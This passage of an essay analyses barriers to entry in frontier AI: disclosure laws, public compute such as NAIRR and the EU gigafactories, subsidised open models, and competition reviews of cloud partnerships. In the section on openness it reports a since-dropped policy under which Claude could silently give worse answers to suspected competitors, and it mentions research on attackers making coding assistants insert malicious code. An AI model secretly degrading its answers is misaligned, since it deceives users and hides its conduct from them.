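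A list of websites would help a newcomer much less. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, already offers a free archive of billions of web pages, and a newcomer would still have to find out which pages improve a model. The question about synthetic data may even help the leaders more than newcomers, because a competitor that answered honestly would reveal whether it had distilled the leaders' models.

A stricter law could require developers to publish their full methods. Mistral would be a useful test because it has experienced researchers but much less money than the leaders. If it caught up soon after such a law took effect, secrecy would look like the main barrier, but if it understood the methods and couldn't afford to use them, the main barrier would look like cost.

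Such a law might also reduce research, because a company has less reason to pay for experiments if its competitors receive the results free. Azoulay and colleagues oppose forcing companies to share their models partly for this reason. They cite evidence that innovation is often weak both when an industry has very little competition and when competition leaves companies too little profit to reward it.

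### Public compute in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers free access to computers, data and models. When it began as a pilot in 2024, Georgetown University's CSET estimated that its initial capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October, supplied 87.5% of that capacity. NAIRR had allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations across all its projects, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is estimated to take almost 300 times as many operations as NAIRR had allocated.

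NAIRR has grown since then, partly through donations. The cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, according to NSF. At $2 an hour, that is worth $2 million. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 could do the same work in about 35 minutes.

The NAIRR programme is now becoming permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that NSF will pay $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate it, and that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Projects described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include a model that identifies crop pests, software for planning cervical cancer treatment, and a study of how attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code. These projects don't need a frontier model, so NAIRR can succeed in supporting such work without adding any frontier developers.

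Azoulay and colleagues suggest that funding agencies could negotiate with the companies that control compute and share it among researchers. They cite a late-1990s agreement in which the US National Institutes of Health helped academics get access to DuPont's genetically modified mice on simple terms. A similar deal for compute could save universities a lot of bargaining. It would help less if a company needed a hundred thousand chips for several months, because the chips' owner would have to turn away paying customers.

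### Europe's gigafactories

The EU plans something much larger. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that would train and run models for companies, researchers and public bodies. The EU and national governments would buy computing time in advance, which should make private investors more willing to pay for construction. This could also make it easier for newcomers to borrow. Anthropic could finance its chips cheaply because Broadcom and Google guaranteed payments, and a government's promise to buy computing time can reassure lenders in a similar way.

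Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion, a total of about $35 billion at $1.15 to the euro. At Epoch AI's prices, that would build and equip slightly less than one gigawatt of capacity, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. For comparison, Broadcom agreed to cover losses on a single $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

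Most of the public money is supposed to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, and only about €1 billion had been committed by July (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). In October the organisers had received no bids, so they moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). They later extended part of the call to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

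The lack of early bids is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, since bidders often wait until the deadline. The European Commission says an informal call in 2025 produced 77 proposals. The delay matters more, because training costs could rise sharply before the sites open. The original plan was to choose the winners in early 2027 and open the sites within 18 months. If the sites open in late 2028 and the cost of leading models keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a frontier training run will cost almost six times as much as it does now.

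The gigafactories would also divide their capacity among several countries and many users. They would help a European developer most by giving it the bulk of one site for months at a time, but that would leave less for the start-ups and researchers the programme is also meant to serve.

### Subsidised open models

Governments can also pay for a model that everyone may use. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, will develop fully open models for science. Unlike most open-weight releases, the institute's earlier models came with their training data and code, so other researchers could study the whole training process.

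The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which ran at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

| Programme | Budget | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's coordinating centre | $35 million over five years | 8 hours |
| Open models for science | $152 million | 1.4 days |
| All NSF spending on AI researchers and infrastructure | $700 million a year | 6.5 days |
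| EU gigafactories, public money | up to €10 billion | 3.5 months |
| EU gigafactories, total | about €30 billion | 10.5 months |

The NSF total, from AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), includes training and research grants, so only part of it pays for compute.

The American programmes are tiny by this measure, but Anthropic may be the wrong comparison for the open-model project. The project's $152 million is slightly more than MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. A public project that spent that much on one general model might stay within about a year of the frontier for a while, but it would need as much or more every year to keep that position. The open-model project's main aim, however, is to help scientists.

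### A large company that gives its models away

Azoulay and colleagues had more hope for a "rogue" technology giant, which would release its models to weaken competitors or help its other businesses. Such a company could benefit from outsiders' improvements, attract researchers who like to publish, and sell services that work with the free model. They thought Meta might do this, but doubted it would continue for long.

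In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could release its models without hurting its business because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. That reason weakened when Meta began charging for its best models, which it now keeps private. Other companies now release models instead. Chinese developers release models near the frontier. Amazon, which released Ergo, sells cloud computing, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people train and run models.

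Meta's openness helped some newcomers. Two of Mistral's founders had worked on Llama, and DeepSeek's first large language model mostly followed Llama's design. Llama reduced both companies' design work, but they still had to find the money for their own training runs, which were the largest cost.

Free models can also discourage new developers. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a free model reduces the profit from building another, so start-ups may turn to applications instead. In Sutton's formula, this is a fall in customers' spending, which leaves room for fewer companies. Anthropic has faced some pressure on prices. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small for a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, but it could be decisive for a start-up.

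### Does openness shift power?

In *Open (for Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that open AI leaves most power with the companies that own compute. An open release can let people inspect, reuse and adapt a model, but it doesn't give them the chips, data and paid labour needed to build another. Many of these people also rely on software that the large companies control, such as Nvidia's programming tools. When outsiders improve an open model, its developer can use their work for free. Companies can also argue against regulation by presenting themselves as open.

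The case of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash partly supports this argument, because other companies with chips soon took most of the model's traffic on OpenRouter. But those companies competed on price, so owning or renting chips didn't let them charge whatever they liked. The argument also fits less well with the success of the Chinese developers, who came within months of the frontier while owning far less compute than Google or Amazon.

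Advocates of open research think secrecy does harm of its own. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, complains in the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities helped invent modern AI but can hardly work with the most advanced systems. Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected.

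Konwinski proposes a "research commons" in which universities, companies and governments would share compute, models and staff. It would not match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes that having fewer resources would lead researchers to ideas those companies had overlooked. DeepSeek's work with slower chips makes this plausible, although it still had thousands of them.

Konwinski also compares AI with the early internet, where open protocols let anyone build a service without permission. The comparison works better for using models than for training them. Once someone has written a protocol, others can adopt it at little cost, whereas each new frontier model requires another expensive training run. Konwinski seems to accept this, since he asks for frontier-scale compute, so he disagrees with Widder, West and Whittaker less than it first appears. All of them think that openness without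 compute leaves outsiders dependent on large companies.

### Competition authorities and cloud partnerships

Competition authorities have looked at whether partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies make compute harder to get. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received rights to shares or revenue, and in some cases the right to be consulted or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

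The staff identified three possible harms:

- Other developers could find it harder to get compute and engineers.
- The partners could find it harder to switch to another cloud company.
- The cloud companies could learn sensitive technical and business information that their competitors don't have.

The report described these as risks and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached similar conclusions in April 2024. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and warned that companies that control compute, data and expertise could restrict access to them. But it didn't block any partnership it reviewed. It found that Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic didn't qualify for a full merger investigation, and in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had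 influence over OpenAI but didn't control it. In a separate inquiry into cloud services, it found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year.

These findings support a version of the cost explanation in which a newcomer may have money but still be unable to get chips on good terms. Rules against exclusive contracts would help such a company but do little for one that can't raise the money. A general ban on partnerships could make entry harder. Anthropic reached the frontier partly because Amazon and Google invested in it. It has since rented compute from several suppliers, including a competitor, so its early partners evidently didn't lock it in.

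### Disclosure for other reasons

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it brings in no new competitors. Writers and publishers can use the EU's public summaries to judge whether a developer probably copied their work. The AI Office can compare a model's compute and training methods with what the company says about the model's risks. Konwinski argues that more researchers should be able to look for mistakes, as they do in medicine and aviation.

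For most of these purposes, a developer doesn't have to publish its recipe. Regulators can read confidential documents, and outside evaluators can examine a company's data under an agreement, as METR did at Anthropic. Stolen documents could still expose developers' secrets, so an office that holds technical files from every leading developer would need very good security.

Publishing the methods themselves carries a larger risk. If other developers had known exactly how to train Claude Mythos Preview, the organisations with early access to it might have had less time to fix their software before criminals had a similar tool. A government also can't withdraw a published method the way it can stop supplying compute to a dangerous project.
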